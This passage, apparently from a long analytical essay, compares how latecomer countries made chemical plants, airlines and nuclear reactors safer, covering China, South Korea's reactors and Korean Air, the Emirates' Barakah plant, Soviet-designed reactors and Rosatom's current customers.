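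### Chemical plants

The chemical industry also has an international safety programme, Responsible Care, which Canadian producers started in 1985 and multinational firms later promoted in China. Ding and Li find that accidents in the Chinese industry declined only modestly. Official figures show that accidents fell from 176 in 2018 to 164 in 2019, but deaths rose from 223 to 274.

The rise was due to one explosion in March 2019, when stored chemical waste blew up at a plant in Xiangshui, in Jiangsu province, and killed 78 people. National inspectors had listed 13 kinds of safety problem at the plant the year before. A worse accident happened in August 2015, when a warehouse full of hazardous chemicals exploded at the port of Tianjin. The warehouse's owners had used personal connections to get their permits, and homes stood much closer to it than the rules allowed. In *Can China ever be safe?*,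 Smith (2015) puts the death toll at 173 and notes that the people arrested included the head of the national work safety agency. He adds that Tianjin differed from the country's daily accidents only in scale.

A voluntary programme led by multinationals is unlikely to reach companies like these two. One was a logistics firm that did not make chemicals, and the other was a small private producer. A reactor operator would find it harder to avoid WANO's attention.

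### Why one country did well twice and badly once

Rising income, the simplest explanation of China's progress, surely helped but does not seem to explain all of it. Simulators and inspectors cost money, and Chinese airlines could also hire experienced pilots from other countries. Before the pandemic, airlines in Xiamen and Qingdao were offering senior pilots $40,000 to $50,000 a year more than big American carriers, according to the USC US-China Institute. But the chemical industry did not make the same progress in the same economy, and Barnett found that newly rich places did not immediately become safe.

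Newer aircraft also helped. China's fleet grew so fast that most of it was young, and the USC US-China Institute reports that Boeing delivered a record 192 aircraft there in 2018, about a quarter of the jets it made that year. New jets are more reliable and give crews better warning of high ground. But mechanics can still return a faulty aircraft to service, as Indonesia's crashes showed, and mistakes by pilots and mechanics caused many of China's crashes in the 1990s. Growing airlines also have to find crews for their new aircraft. In 2007 China expected to need nearly 9,000 new pilots within a few years, and its representative at ICAO worried that recent graduates were very inexperienced. The CAAC raised the minimum experience for new pilots rather than lowering it to fill the jobs.

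New York University's Marron Institute emphasises leadership. Crash rates stayed high in the late 1990s even though China was already open to foreign advice. In 2002 the country's leaders gave Yang a clear target, wide discretion and the power to shut down airlines or dismiss regulators, and the 2008 Olympics set a deadline. This is a serious objection to crediting outside help alone. But Yang took over just after two crashes in one month, one of which was arson, so the record would probably have looked better under almost any successor. Leaders also put pressure on the chemical industry, yet the arrests after Tianjin did not prevent Xiangshui less than four years later.

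John Yasuda, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, puts more weight on how the state organised its regulators. His *Explaining Policy Failure in China* draws on more than 200 interviews about aviation, finance and food. By the 1990s the CAAC had separated from the military and become the only regulator of civil aviation, so Yang could close routes and airports, delay aircraft deliveries and threaten to revoke licences without negotiating with rival ministries or local governments. In food regulation, many agencies and provinces ran their own schemes, and standards that worked in one province did not spread to others. At one point several major cities closed their markets to farmed fish from Shandong because they disagreed about what counted as safe.

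The chemical industry looks more like the food industry than like aviation. It has tens of thousands of firms, local governments depend on them for jobs and taxes, and several agencies share responsibility for them. In *China's Policy Failures*, Yasuda describes asking food regulators in several towns whether they would close a factory with a 20% chance of a safety incident, then 40%, 60% and 80%. The regulators kept asking whether the factory had done something wrong. A regulator who thinks this way will be strict with a chemical plant only after an explosion.

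Strict central control contributed to flight delays. Chinese flights were delayed by an average of 43 minutes, against 27 minutes worldwide, partly because the military controls at least 70% of the airspace. An airline executive told Yasuda that controllers left about three minutes between aircraft, where 90 seconds would have been usual. Some of China's aviation safety therefore comes from wide margins that delay passengers. Other latecomers could adopt such margins without help from abroad, if their airlines and passengers would accept the delays.

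Yasuda and Ding partly disagree about whether people in Chinese aviation report problems. Boeing's chief adviser in China told Yasuda that no pilot would mention a problem on the runway, for fear of being fired. Ding agrees that fear of punishment was once a main obstacle to reporting, but says China achieved rigorous reporting by punishing those who failed to report, whereas the American system protects people who do. Yasuda and Ding may both be right, because the threat of punishment works much better for a scraped wingtip, which somebody will find anyway, than for a pilot's private doubt about an approach procedure, which nobody else can discover.

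The industries differ in several ways at once:

| | Nuclear power | Airlines | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | A few state-owned groups | Dozens of airlines | Tens of thousands of firms |
| Regulation | Central | Central, under one agency | Several agencies, much of it local |
| Foreign leverage | Reactor vendors, especially at first | Aircraft makers and landing rights | Little over domestic firms |
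| Harm to other firms from one accident | Large | Large | Smaller |
| Result | No known serious accident | Very large improvement | Modest decline, two disasters |

Every row of the table except the last would lead us to expect the same result. With three industries and at least four explanations that fit them, we can't tell how much each explanation contributed. The explanations also depend on each other. WANO can visit every Chinese plant partly because a few state companies own them all, and IATA could audit every airline only because the CAAC let it. I think much of the content of the aviation reforms came from foreign help, and that the regulator enforced them.

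### What three cases cannot settle

Ding and Li chose all three industries because each had an active association and became safer. Choosing cases this way is sensible for studying how associations might work, but it gives weak evidence on whether they are needed, because the study includes no industry that improved without an association and none where an active association achieved nothing.

A determined Chinese government can make a dangerous industry much safer without a peer-review association like WANO. Official deaths in Chinese coal mines fell from almost 7,000 in 2002 to about 225 in 2020, although output more than doubled. The government closed thousands of small mines and enforced its rules more strictly in the rest, and no foreign peers graded the mine managers. The high-speed rail network is now several times as long as it was at the time of the Wenzhou crash, and it has not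 had another accident on that scale. An association may still make such improvements faster or larger, but testing that would require a comparison with similar industries that lacked one.

Ding and Li also interviewed no Chinese practitioners. People who work for an international association or a foreign manufacturer know what they taught, but they are less likely to know what a Chinese plant manager was already planning or which advice the staff later ignored. They also have some interest in believing that their work mattered. Yasuda did speak to former CAAC officials, airline executives and pilots, and in his account the regulator led the changes and foreigners assisted. The difference between the two accounts may partly reflect whom the researchers could reach.

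Some of the data come from the Chinese state. This matters more for reactors than for airlines, because an event at a reactor may be recorded only in a log, while an airliner crash leaves wreckage and grieving families and often brings investigators from a foreign manufacturer.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

The region has a low accident rate in IATA's recent figures. Even so, Eulerpool's *China's aviation authority strengthens safety measures after deadliest year since 2018* reports that early in 2025 the CAAC ordered a review of hidden risks across the industry, from flight routes to runways. The title refers to deaths worldwide in 2024, most of which were on foreign airlines. Yang likewise used to urge his managers to re-examine their own safety whenever a jet crashed anywhere.

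China has become less open about serious air crashes. In 2004, foreign investigators reached the crash site at Baotou within hours. But two years after the China Eastern crash of March 2022, the progress statement from China's aviation regulator still gave no cause. Airlines outside China that fly the same type of Boeing 737 have had to rely on leaks for information about the crash.

The hard part of China's nuclear expansion is still to come. At the end of 2025 the country had 59 commercial reactors, which had produced 89.1% of their maximum output that year (their load factor). Over the previous five years the government had approved 46 more reactors, while only 11 had started up. It approved another eight in 2026, according to China Daily's *8 new nuclear reactors given full approval* (2026). Together with earlier approvals, these commit the country to a fleet of about 120, twice the number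 at the end of 2025. Of these, 36 are under construction, 49% of the world's total, according to ANI's *China's Nuclear Capacity Rises 87% in a Decade* (2026).

These reactors will need crews, so the concern that Tu and Livingston raised about training applies as much now as it did in 2011. China is in a better position to address it because it has dozens of operating plants where new staff can learn. It also builds reactors in batches of six to ten to a standard design, taking six years on average, compared with nine worldwide. World Nuclear News' *New Chinese reactors reach start-up milestones* (2026) reports that the latest two, at Changjiang and Taipingling, are both Hualong Ones. Operators can apply lessons from one Hualong One to the others, but a design flaw can also affect them all, and none has run for more than about six years.

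Foreign vendors are also becoming less involved. *中国核电工程建设规模稳居世界第一* (科技日报, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the equipment in new plants is Chinese-made. Fewer French, Russian or American engineers will be on site to notice a problem, as the French designer did at Taishan, so WANO's visits matter more than they did when China was buying its reactors abroad. But the statistics will become more useful, because a fleet of 120 reactors would add 1,000 reactor-years in little more than eight years, while China needed three decades for its first 407.

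## Reactors bought from abroad: South Korea, the Emirates and Soviet-designed plants

China now makes most of its own reactor equipment, but like most latecomers it started by buying reactors from other countries. A buyer often needs the vendor's fuel and maintenance for decades after its first crews are trained. How dangerous this is depends on how good the vendor's standards are and whether anyone in the buying country can judge them.

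### How South Korea learned to build reactors

Westinghouse built South Korea's first power reactor, Kori 1, under a turnkey contract, which makes the vendor responsible for everything until it hands over a finished plant. Korean companies then took on more of the work with each group of reactors.

| Reactors | In service | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Kori 1 and 2, Wolsong 1 | 1978–83 | American and Canadian vendors delivered complete plants |
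| Kori 3 and 4, Yonggwang 1 and 2, Ulchin 1 and 2 | 1985–89 | The Korean utility managed the projects and bought reactors, turbines and engineering separately |
| Yonggwang 3 and 4 | 1995–96 | Korean firms were the main contractors and designed the reactors jointly with an American vendor |
| Ulchin 3 and 4 | 1998–99 | Korean firms built their own standard design, based on the previous pair |
| Shin-Kori 3 | 2016 | First of a larger Korean design, the APR-1400 |

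The most important step was the 1987 contract for Yonggwang 3 and 4. Combustion Engineering, an American vendor with few orders at home, agreed to hand over its design documents and computer codes and to let Korean engineers work on the design alongside its own staff in Connecticut. By helping to design a reactor that they would have to license and build themselves, the Koreans learned much of the tacit knowledge that documents alone would have left out, such as why the designers had rejected an alternative or how far they trusted a calculation.

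South Korea took twenty years to get from Kori 1 to the first reactor of its standard design, and even then it kept buying the main coolant pumps, the control system and some design software abroad. Westinghouse, which had acquired Combustion Engineering's reactor business, maintained that the APR-1400 still contained its technology. Westinghouse and the Korean companies settled that dispute only in January 2025.

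### What went wrong after the Koreans had mastered the technology

By the usual measures, South Korea had become one of the best nuclear operators in the world. In most years of the 2000s, its reactors produced more than 90% of their maximum output. Two scandals then exposed major problems that those figures didn't measure.

On the evening of 9 February 2012, while Kori 1 was shut for refuelling, a mistake during a test cut off its outside power. One emergency diesel generator was under maintenance and the other failed to start. The plant had no power for about twelve minutes, and the cooling water around the fuel warmed from 37 to 58 °C before workers restored an outside line. Nobody was hurt and the fuel was undamaged, but the plant's managers agreed to keep the blackout out of the records. The regulator's inspectors stationed at the site did not notice. The blackout became public a month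 later because a Busan city councillor heard about it from a conversation in a restaurant and asked the company.

In November 2012 South Korea's government announced that eight suppliers had forged 60 quality certificates covering thousands of parts, most of them installed at Yonggwang 5 and 6. The operator had learned of the forgeries from an outside tip. The government shut both reactors while workers replaced the parts. In a more serious case the following May, investigators acting on an anonymous tip to the regulator found that a testing firm had altered results for control cables in four newer reactors. The cables, which carry signals to safety equipment during an accident, had failed tests that simulated accident conditions. Prosecutors eventually indicted about 100 people, including a former chief executive of the operating company.

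Mastering the technology had made this kind of fraud easier. When Westinghouse delivered a complete plant, it was responsible for the quality of the parts. Once Korean firms supplied the parts, tested them and approved the tests, the checks depended on a small group of companies that hired one another's former staff. A buyer that becomes independent of its vendor loses an outside check, and South Korea had not replaced it with an equally strong domestic one.

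But countries that adopted nuclear power earlier have had fraud of this kind too. Tokyo Electric admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records for years, after a whistleblower who had worked for an American contractor reported it. In 2016 the French authorities learned that a forge at Le Creusot had been falsifying the manufacturing records of reactor parts for decades. So comparing the countries in the same years gives no clear reason to think South Korea was worse than France or Japan. The Korean faults do stand out for how they were found. A city councillor and anonymous informants exposed them after the operator's own checks and routine inspections had failed to do so.

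### The Emirates hire a regulator

The United Arab Emirates chose a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) in December 2009, before the scandals, to build four APR-1400s at Barakah. The country had created its nuclear regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), only three months earlier. William Travers, who had run operations at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission from 1998 to 2004, had begun setting up FANR in 2008, according to MEED's *William Travers* (2013). He became its first director general.

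The law reserved seats on FANR's board for Emiratis, but the authority recruited much of its senior technical staff abroad. It could also adapt existing rules, and the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) noted that the similarity between Korean and American regulations had greatly helped it write its own so quickly. FANR had cooperation agreements with both countries' regulators. More than 200 of its staff and outside experts then spent 18 months reviewing the 9,000-page application for KEPCO's design before FANR approved construction of the first two units in July 2012.

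The reviewers who visited in 2011 were worried about the schedule. The owner planned to pour the first concrete in July 2012 and begin commercial operation on 1 May 2017. The reviewers asked whether FANR could build up its staff fast enough, and how people would see a delay caused by a staff shortage or by FANR's doubts about the plant's safety. FANR's managers replied that they would not compromise safety to keep to the timetable. The reviewers also warned against depending too much on a few key people.

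Staff figures from later years suggest that FANR did not rush to send its foreigners home.

| | Staff | Emirati | Foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| During construction | 202 | 125 | 77 |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | about 82 |
| March 2026 | 245 | 79% | about 51 |

The first row comes from NS Energy, the second from Emirates 24/7 and the third from Aletihad (2026). During construction, foreigners held 63 of the 146 jobs in operations, where the technical work is done. FANR raised the Emirati share mainly by adding Emiratis, and cut the number of foreigners only after the 2018 count. By October 2026 its director general was an Emirati, Hamad Al Kaabi.

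### Waiting for the operators

The reactors were nearly finished well before the people who would run them were ready. In autumn 2017, when Unit 1 was 96% complete, an IAEA team spent more than two weeks at Barakah and listed 21 issues. For example, managers spent too little effective time observing work in the plant, and the operator needed to supervise its maintenance contractors better. The operator also had to make sure that its procedures and training reflected every design change the builder made, since such changes are easily missed when one organisation builds a plant and another takes it over.

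The Emirati nuclear company owns 82% of the operator, Nawah, and KEPCO owns 18%. In May 2018 Nawah postponed fuel loading to late 2019 or early 2020. Nawah's *Next phase of preparations for Barakah* (2018) attributes the delay to the time its operators needed to finish preparing and obtain regulatory approval. FANR had required a report on the operator's readiness, which an IAEA team singled out that year as a good practice for other newcomers, according to Zawya's *FANR hosts IAEA nuclear infrastructure review mission*. A WANO team judged Unit 1 ready after a visit in November 2019. FANR issued the operating licence in February 2020, and commercial operation began in April 2021, almost four years after the original target.

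Training was not the only reason for the delay. Emirati crews were supposed to learn on Shin-Kori 3, the first APR-1400, but the Korean cable scandal held up its start until 2016. Builders also had to repair voids in the concrete of containment buildings at Barakah. NucNet's *Startup of unit is now about two years behind schedule* reported that the owner gave no reason when the date slipped again. The whole four-year delay therefore can't be treated as proof of a good safety culture. Still, the country left a nearly complete reactor idle while its staff trained, whereas pessimists about latecomers would expect a proud government to rush ahead. Waiting was easier for the Emirates because they had money and plenty of gas-fired power. A country that needed the electricity to repay a loan would have found it much harder.

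The other units followed in March 2022, February 2023 and September 2024. By December 2026 the four had about 16 reactor-years of commercial operation between them, far too few for a clean record to prove much.

A better test came in May 2026, when a drone set fire to an electrical generator outside the plant's inner perimeter. Unit 3 lost outside power and ran its safety systems on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours. The Arms Control Association (2026) calls it the first known case of a military attack cutting off an operating commercial reactor's outside power. The diesels worked, unlike those at Kori, and the government informed the IAEA promptly. At the government's request, six IAEA experts spent eight days in the country that autumn. They found that the staff had responded effectively, and they recommended more resilient infrastructure, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA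 says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). A fire is much harder to hide than a failed test, so the prompt report is weaker evidence of openness than it would have been at Kori.

The Emirates still depend on South Korea for much else. A Korean company does most of the maintenance under a long-term agreement, and another has designed and made the fuel for the plant's first 12 fuel cycles, according to MEED's *Enec signs nuclear fuel deal for UAE's Barakah plant* (2026). But the country's own regulator, FANR, judged whether the vendor's work was good enough. FANR consulted the Korean regulator, but its head was American and its experts came from many countries.

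### When the supplier's own standards were poor

Buyers of Soviet reactors in the 1970s could not have relied on the vendor's home regulator either, because the designs themselves had safety flaws. The oldest Soviet pressurised-water reactors, the VVER-440/230s, had no full containment building, and their emergency cooling could handle only a small pipe break. The RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, could gain power as its cooling water boiled away. Soviet designers had known of dangerous behaviour in the RBMK since the 1975 Leningrad accident but did not properly warn its operators.

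Finland also bought two Soviet reactors for its Loviisa plant and started them in 1977 and 1980. Its regulator insisted on a containment building, so the utility added one using Westinghouse technology, along with control equipment from Siemens. Both reactors contributed to Finland's excellent reliability record. Finland was as new to nuclear power as Bulgaria, which started its first Soviet reactor in 1974, but Finland could reject what the vendor offered, and its engineers knew what to ask for.

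After the Soviet bloc collapsed, Western governments learned how bad conditions were elsewhere. In June 1991 an IAEA team found the four older reactors at Kozloduy in Bulgaria in such poor condition that it urged the government to shut them until the operator had made repairs. The plant supplied more than a third of the country's electricity, and many of its Soviet specialists had left. WANO organised an emergency programme with European money, and staff from the French plant at Bugey worked alongside the Bulgarians. Since its foundation in 1989, WANO had also arranged for crews from Soviet-designed plants to visit Western ones. These visits cost little and let operators see what a clean, well-labelled plant looked like.

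The G7 agreed on a larger programme at its Munich summit in 1992. The programme was meant to improve daily operation, make the most urgent technical repairs and strengthen regulators while countries prepared to close the most dangerous reactors. The European Community paid for much of it through its aid programmes for the region. In 1993 donors set up the Nuclear Safety Account at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which collected about €260 million in the 1990s. Western assistance totalled roughly $2 billion by the end of the decade.

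### Grants and promises

The EBRD's grants came with conditions. Lithuania received money for urgent repairs at Ignalina, which had two RBMKs, and in return promised not to replace the reactors' fuel channels. These tubes, which hold the fuel, wear out, so the promise limited each reactor's life. Bulgaria and Russia also accepted conditions on their oldest reactors. But the promises usually depended on finding replacement power, and once the repairs were done, the donors had little left to withhold.

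In 1994 the US General Accounting Office warned that the improvements might encourage countries to keep running reactors that the donors wanted closed. In a 1998 report, the European Court of Auditors criticised the European Commission for having too few qualified staff, relying heavily on outside consultants and spending the aid slowly. The European programmes had committed about €800 million, but the Commission had paid out well under half of it. Deliveries of equipment to Russia had also stalled because Western firms wanted protection from liability if a reactor they had worked on had an accident.

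Membership of the European Union was a much stronger incentive. The EU required Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria to close eight reactors in total as a condition of joining.

| Reactors | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ignalina 1 and 2, Lithuania | RBMK | Closed in 2004 and 2009 for EU accession |
| Bohunice V1, two units, Slovakia | VVER-440/230 | Upgraded, then closed in 2006 and 2008 for EU accession |
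| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | VVER-440/230 | Closed in 2002 and 2006 for EU accession |
| Chernobyl 3, Ukraine | RBMK | Closed in 2000 under an agreement with the G7 |
| Kola 1 and 2, Russia | VVER-440/230 | Upgraded and still licensed long after their original closing dates |
| Dukovany, Paks, Bohunice V2, Mochovce | VVER-440/213, a later model | Upgraded and still running |
| Kozloduy 5 and 6, Temelín | VVER-1000, with full containment | Upgraded and still running |

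Russia received similar aid for similar reactors but had no prospect of joining the EU, and it extended the reactors' operating lives. This comparison is about the closest thing to an experiment in this history, and it suggests that technical aid alone could make old reactors safer but could not get them closed.

The incentive also ended once a country joined the EU, and it was crude. Slovakia agreed to close Bohunice V1 just after finishing an expensive reconstruction of the plant. In 2002 an IAEA team found that the upgrades at Kozloduy 3 and 4 compared well with those at plants of similar age elsewhere, but Bulgaria still had to shut both reactors. The EU had no binding nuclear safety rules for its own members until 2009, so candidates could fairly complain that nobody had told them what standard their reactors had failed.

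Closure was expensive too. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2016 that by 2020 the EU would have given the three countries €3.8 billion to dismantle the eight reactors and offset the effects of losing them, about twice the cost of all the earlier assistance. It estimated that decommissioning would cost at least €5.7 billion in total, excluding final disposal of the waste, and found that work in the most radioactive areas had hardly begun.

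No upgraded reactor has had a core melt. As with China, that is weak evidence by itself, but engineers fixed specific known weaknesses, and better emergency cooling reduces the danger even if it is never needed. The region's most serious event since then involved a Western supplier. In April 2003, at Paks in Hungary, 30 fuel assemblies overheated and broke up in a cleaning tank that Framatome had designed and was operating. Both the Hungarian regulator and an IAEA team concluded that the plant and the regulator had trusted the contractor too readily. The Hungarians had been told for ten years that Western practice was better, which may have made that mistake more likely.

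### Rosatom's customers in 2026

Russia is again the main supplier to countries new to nuclear power. Its current export model, the VVER-1200, has a double containment and a device to catch the core if it melts, and several of these reactors have been running in Russia and Belarus for years. The old Soviet design faults are therefore no longer the main concern. But Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, often provides the money, fuel and experienced staff along with the reactor.

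| | Ownership and operation | Russian money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Rooppur | State-owned, with Russian help during the trial run | Loan for 90% of $12.65 billion | Unit 1 first supplied power on 17 November; Unit 2 due to start in 2027 |
| Turkey, Akkuyu | Rosatom builds, owns and operates | Rosatom finances the plant and sells the power | Unit 1 due to start in December |
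| Egypt, El Dabaa | State-owned, with Russian help in operation and maintenance | $25 billion of $30 billion | Four units under construction, the first due in 2028 |

The financial terms are from Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Power Worldwide*. They calculated that Bangladesh's loan equaled almost half of the country's foreign debt at the time, and reported outside observers' doubts that Egypt's regulator had enough skilled people for the project.

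So far neither Bangladesh nor Turkey has rushed to start its reactors. Fuel reached Rooppur in October 2023, but the regulator did not license the first unit until April 2026, and the reactor achieved its first chain reaction on 11 October, World Nuclear News reported. Fuel arrived at Akkuyu in April 2023, shortly before a Turkish general election. *Akkuyu 1 set for next stage of pre-commissioning activities* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Rosatom was still testing the plant and hoped for a licence by the end of the year. The Greek news site Madata.GR (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for commercial power. After the politicians' ceremonies, both plants waited years for equipment, grid connections and approvals. These delays could have resulted from poor management as easily as from caution, and neither country has published enough to tell which.

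Turkey depends on Rosatom most for running the plant. Under the build-own-operate contract, Rosatom will operate the reactors, and its decades of experience remove much of the danger of an untrained first crew. But Turkey's regulator, founded in 2018, will have to supervise a foreign state's company that expects to supply about 10% of the country's electricity. Sorge and her colleagues report that the company has a guaranteed price for half of its output. Whenever the regulator shuts down a reactor, it therefore reduces both the company's income and Turkey's electricity supply.

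Bangladesh will own and run the Rooppur plant itself, but its regulator has relied heavily on Russian regulatory bodies for technical help. This is cheaper than recruiting staff from around the world, as the Emirates did, but the people who advise on the licence come from the vendor's country. In May 2025, Bangladeshi newspapers reported that the operating company had dismissed 18 employees after protests over working conditions and management. The dismissals may make other workers more reluctant to report faults.

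Belarus, which started its first VVER-1200 in 2020, shows the risk of secrecy. In July 2016 workers let a reactor vessel slip while lifting it. The public learned about it about two weeks later from a local opposition activist, and the authorities confirmed it only after that. Rosatom replaced the vessel, though it said the vessel was undamaged. As in South Korea, someone outside the industry exposed the problem, but South Korea had elected councillors, a free press and a hotline for informants.

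### Who is ready for a reactor?

Future newcomers may well lack such safeguards. Sorge and colleagues compared 177 countries by their nuclear plans in 2017 and found that potential newcomers tended to be less democratic than countries with no interest in nuclear power. They suggest that governments facing little opposition find it easier to choose an expensive and controversial technology. Their study covers which countries want reactors, not how safely they run them, but the Korean and Belarusian cases give a reason to think the two are connected.

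The broadest study of readiness, Michael Ford and Ahmed Abdulla's *New methods for evaluating energy infrastructure development risks*, compares the economic and institutional performance of 126 nations from 2001 to 2015, using measures such as corruption, the rule of law, regulatory quality and political stability. Their technique, data envelopment analysis, gives each country the weights that favour it most, rather than weights chosen by experts, and then calculates how far it still falls short of the best performers. A country with a low score therefore does badly even on its most favourable weighting.

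The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Many Countries Are Ready for Nuclear-Powered Electricity?* found that about 80% of new nuclear capacity would go to countries in the better half of its ranking, while 85% of the potential growth in demand for low-carbon electricity is in the worse half. Malaysia, Vietnam, Oman and Qatar ranked above the median on both economics and institutions. Thailand and Saudi Arabia were strong economically but weaker institutionally. For riskier countries, the study suggests build-own-operate contracts like Turkey's.

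These scores describe a whole state, and a nuclear programme can be much better or worse than the rest of the state. China's aviation regulator became effective while its chemical regulators did not. The Emirates hired people from abroad whose experience would not have shown up in any national index in 2009. South Korea in 1978 was a fairly poor, military-backed dictatorship that would presumably have scored badly on institutions, yet it went on to run its reactors well by most measures. Its worst scandals came to light after it had become rich and democratic, partly because people were then freer to expose them. Nobody has yet checked whether low-scoring countries have more reactor accidents or near misses, and this would be hard to check because there have been so few accidents.

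Other studies examine whether countries build reactors at all, which is less directly related to safety. *Challenges in nuclear energy adoption* (Kim, Yasmine and colleagues, 2023) follows 51 countries that had shown interest in nuclear power between 1960 and 2020 but had no reactor in operation by the end of that period. Governments were more likely to shelve their plans after a major accident anywhere in the world or a change of leader. This helps predict which countries will build reactors, but it also means that those which do are a selected group, with governments that lasted or were not easily put off by accidents in other countries. Good institutions do not guarantee that a country goes ahead. Budnitz and colleagues note that Vietnam, which Ford and Abdulla rank above the median, cancelled its programme in 2016 because the estimated cost had doubled.

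The industry's own *Assessment of readiness and progress towards national targets for nuclear capacity*, from the World Nuclear Association, grades countries on four criteria, including their policies and their institutions and infrastructure. The grades measure how well prepared a country is to meet its own building targets, so a government could improve its grade by removing obstacles that a cautious regulator had created.

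To judge safety, it would be more useful to know how many of the regulator's technical staff have worked on reactors before, how many of its advisers come from countries other than the vendor's, and whether the regulator has ever made the operator wait. The Emirates could have answered all three questions well before Barakah started. Outsiders can so far answer them only in part for Rooppur and Akkuyu.

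## Korean Air and the argument about national culture

The Emirates could hire foreigners to run a regulator, but a latecomer that builds a large industry has to staff most of it with its own people. If they grew up keeping quiet in front of their superiors, training from abroad may achieve little. Both sides of the argument about national culture cite Korean Air, which was one of the most dangerous large airlines in the world in the 1990s and then went 25 years without a fatal crash.

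### The crashes

| Year and place | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1983, near Sakhalin | 269 | A Soviet fighter shot the aircraft down after it strayed off course |
| 1987, Andaman Sea | 115 | A bomb planted by North Korean agents exploded |
| 1989, Tripoli | 79 | The crew descended in fog without seeing the runway |
| 1997, Guam | 228 | The crew flew into a hill three miles from the airport |
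| April 1999, Shanghai (cargo) | 8 | The crew confused metres with feet |
| December 1999, Stansted, England (cargo) | 4 | The captain followed a faulty instrument |

Two attacks caused more than half of these deaths, so the total is a poor measure of how well the airline flew. But Korean Air was also losing aircraft in ordinary accidents. *The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes*, a chapter of Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* (2008), gives its loss rate for 1988–98 as 4.79 aircraft per million departures, about seventeen times that of United Airlines.

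Guam is American territory, so the US National Transportation Safety Board led the inquiry. The airport's glide slope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down at the right angle, was out of service. The pilot James Albright notes in his case study (2013) that the captain told his crew this before the approach, but then kept asking whether the glide slope was working. He descended too early, at night and in rain. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) attributes the crash to the captain's poor briefing and flying, and to the failure of the first officer and flight engineer to monitor and cross-check him. It lists as contributing factors his fatigue, the airline's inadequate training, and the FAA's deliberate restriction of a system that could have warned the controllers roughly a minute before impact.

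The investigators did not name Korean culture as a cause. They also found that the first officer challenged the captain directly and called for him to abandon the landing, though only in the last few seconds. The crew's ages don't fit the deference explanation well either, since the captain was 42 and the flight engineer was 57.

The crash at Stansted fits the argument much better. The captain's attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is banking, had failed. The first officer's display was correct and an alarm sounded repeatedly, but he said nothing as the captain rolled the aircraft into the ground. At Shanghai, by contrast, the first officer did speak up, but he twice confirmed to the captain that their assigned altitude was 1,500 feet, when it was 1,500 metres. The captain believed him and pushed the nose down. In 1994 a Korean first officer struggled with his Canadian captain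 for the controls of an Airbus landing on Jeju island. The jet overran the runway and burned, though everyone escaped.

### Sanctions and reforms

After the Shanghai crash, Delta and Air France suspended their code-sharing with Korean Air. According to Gladwell, President Kim Dae-jung said the country's credibility was at stake and moved the presidential flight to Korean Air's rival Asiana. The US Defense Department told its staff to avoid the airline. The FAA moved South Korea to Category 2 in August 2001 and restored its rating that December.

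The FAA's downgrade came more than a year after the reforms started, so it can't have prompted them, but the loss of Delta's business may have. Delta withdrew this commercial benefit but didn't cut off contact. In 2000 Korean Air put a retired Delta executive, David Greenberg, in charge of flight operations, and that June it founded the SkyTeam alliance with Delta, Air France and Aeroméxico.

Greenberg handed training to a Boeing subsidiary with foreign instructors and required pilots to become proficient in English. The airline based promotion more on merit and less on seniority and air force connections. Instructors taught junior pilots to challenge the captain as part of crew resource management, a method that American airlines had developed after their own crashes in the 1970s.

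Official inquiries reconstructed Korean Air's crashes almost second by second, but most of what is known about its reforms comes from interviews with the managers who carried them out. Those managers had strong reasons to describe the reforms as a success, and nobody measured which ones changed how pilots behaved.

### Power distance

The cultural explanation rests on the work of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who surveyed IBM's employees in dozens of countries. One of his measures, power distance, is how far people accept inequality and defer to those above them. In a cockpit, high power distance could make a first officer hint at a danger instead of stating it.

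Gladwell applied this idea to Guam. He read remarks by the first officer and flight engineer about the rain and the weather radar as warnings too polite for a tired captain to notice. He also thought the switch to English freed pilots from the many levels of deference in Korean. In an interview quoted in MPR News' *Why do airplanes crash?* (2008), he dismissed old aircraft and badly trained pilots as explanations and blamed a "cultural legacy". But his own chapter quotes an internal report that expresses doubt about whether first officers on the airline's older 747s could land if the captain became incapacitated. The aircraft lost at Guam and Stansted were both older 747s. A first officer of any nationality has good reason to defer to the captain if he could not land the aircraft himself.

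What pilots say about authority differs by country. Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt, psychologists at the University of Texas, surveyed airline crews around the world. Merritt's 2000 analysis used answers from about 9,400 pilots in 19 countries, all of them men, so neither occupation nor sex could explain the differences. When she used questions better suited to pilots than Hofstede's own, her country scores for power distance correlated with his at 0.87. She concluded that national culture influences pilots in addition to the profession they share.

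However, the surveys measured pilots' attitudes and did not track their accidents. According to Gladwell, South Korean pilots had the second-highest power distance of the 19 countries, behind Brazil's. Yet Hofstede gave South Korea as a whole a power distance score of only 60, below France at 68 and Mexico at 81. If Korean pilots were more deferential than Koreans in general, part of the reason may have been that many of Korean Air's captains came from the air force, where they had outranked their future first officers.

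### A test with 68 countries

Enomoto and Geisler (2017) tested Gladwell's hypothesis in *Culture and Plane Crashes*. Earlier studies had found more accidents in countries with higher power distance, but had not controlled for wealth or bad weather. Enomoto and Geisler counted accidents in 68 countries from 1970 to 2012 and controlled for the number of flights, income per head and precipitation in freezing months. Power distance was still significantly related to accidents, but the effect was small, about the same size as that of income. An increase of one standard deviation in power distance went with an increase of 0.06 standard deviations in accidents.

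The small effect is also less certain than its statistical significance suggests, because the model predicts the number of accidents rather than the rate. The model adds half an accident over the 43 years for each extra point of power distance, whether a country makes a hundred thousand flights or three hundred million. The published coefficients predict more than 50 accidents for South Korea and more than 60 for Malaysia, but the data show 15 and 5.

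| Country | Power distance | Accidents per million flights, 1970–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 104 | 0.8 |
| Qatar | 80 | 2.8 |
| Sudan | 80 | 135 |
| France | 68 | 6.3 |
| South Korea | 60 | 2.6 |
| United States | 40 | 4.5 |

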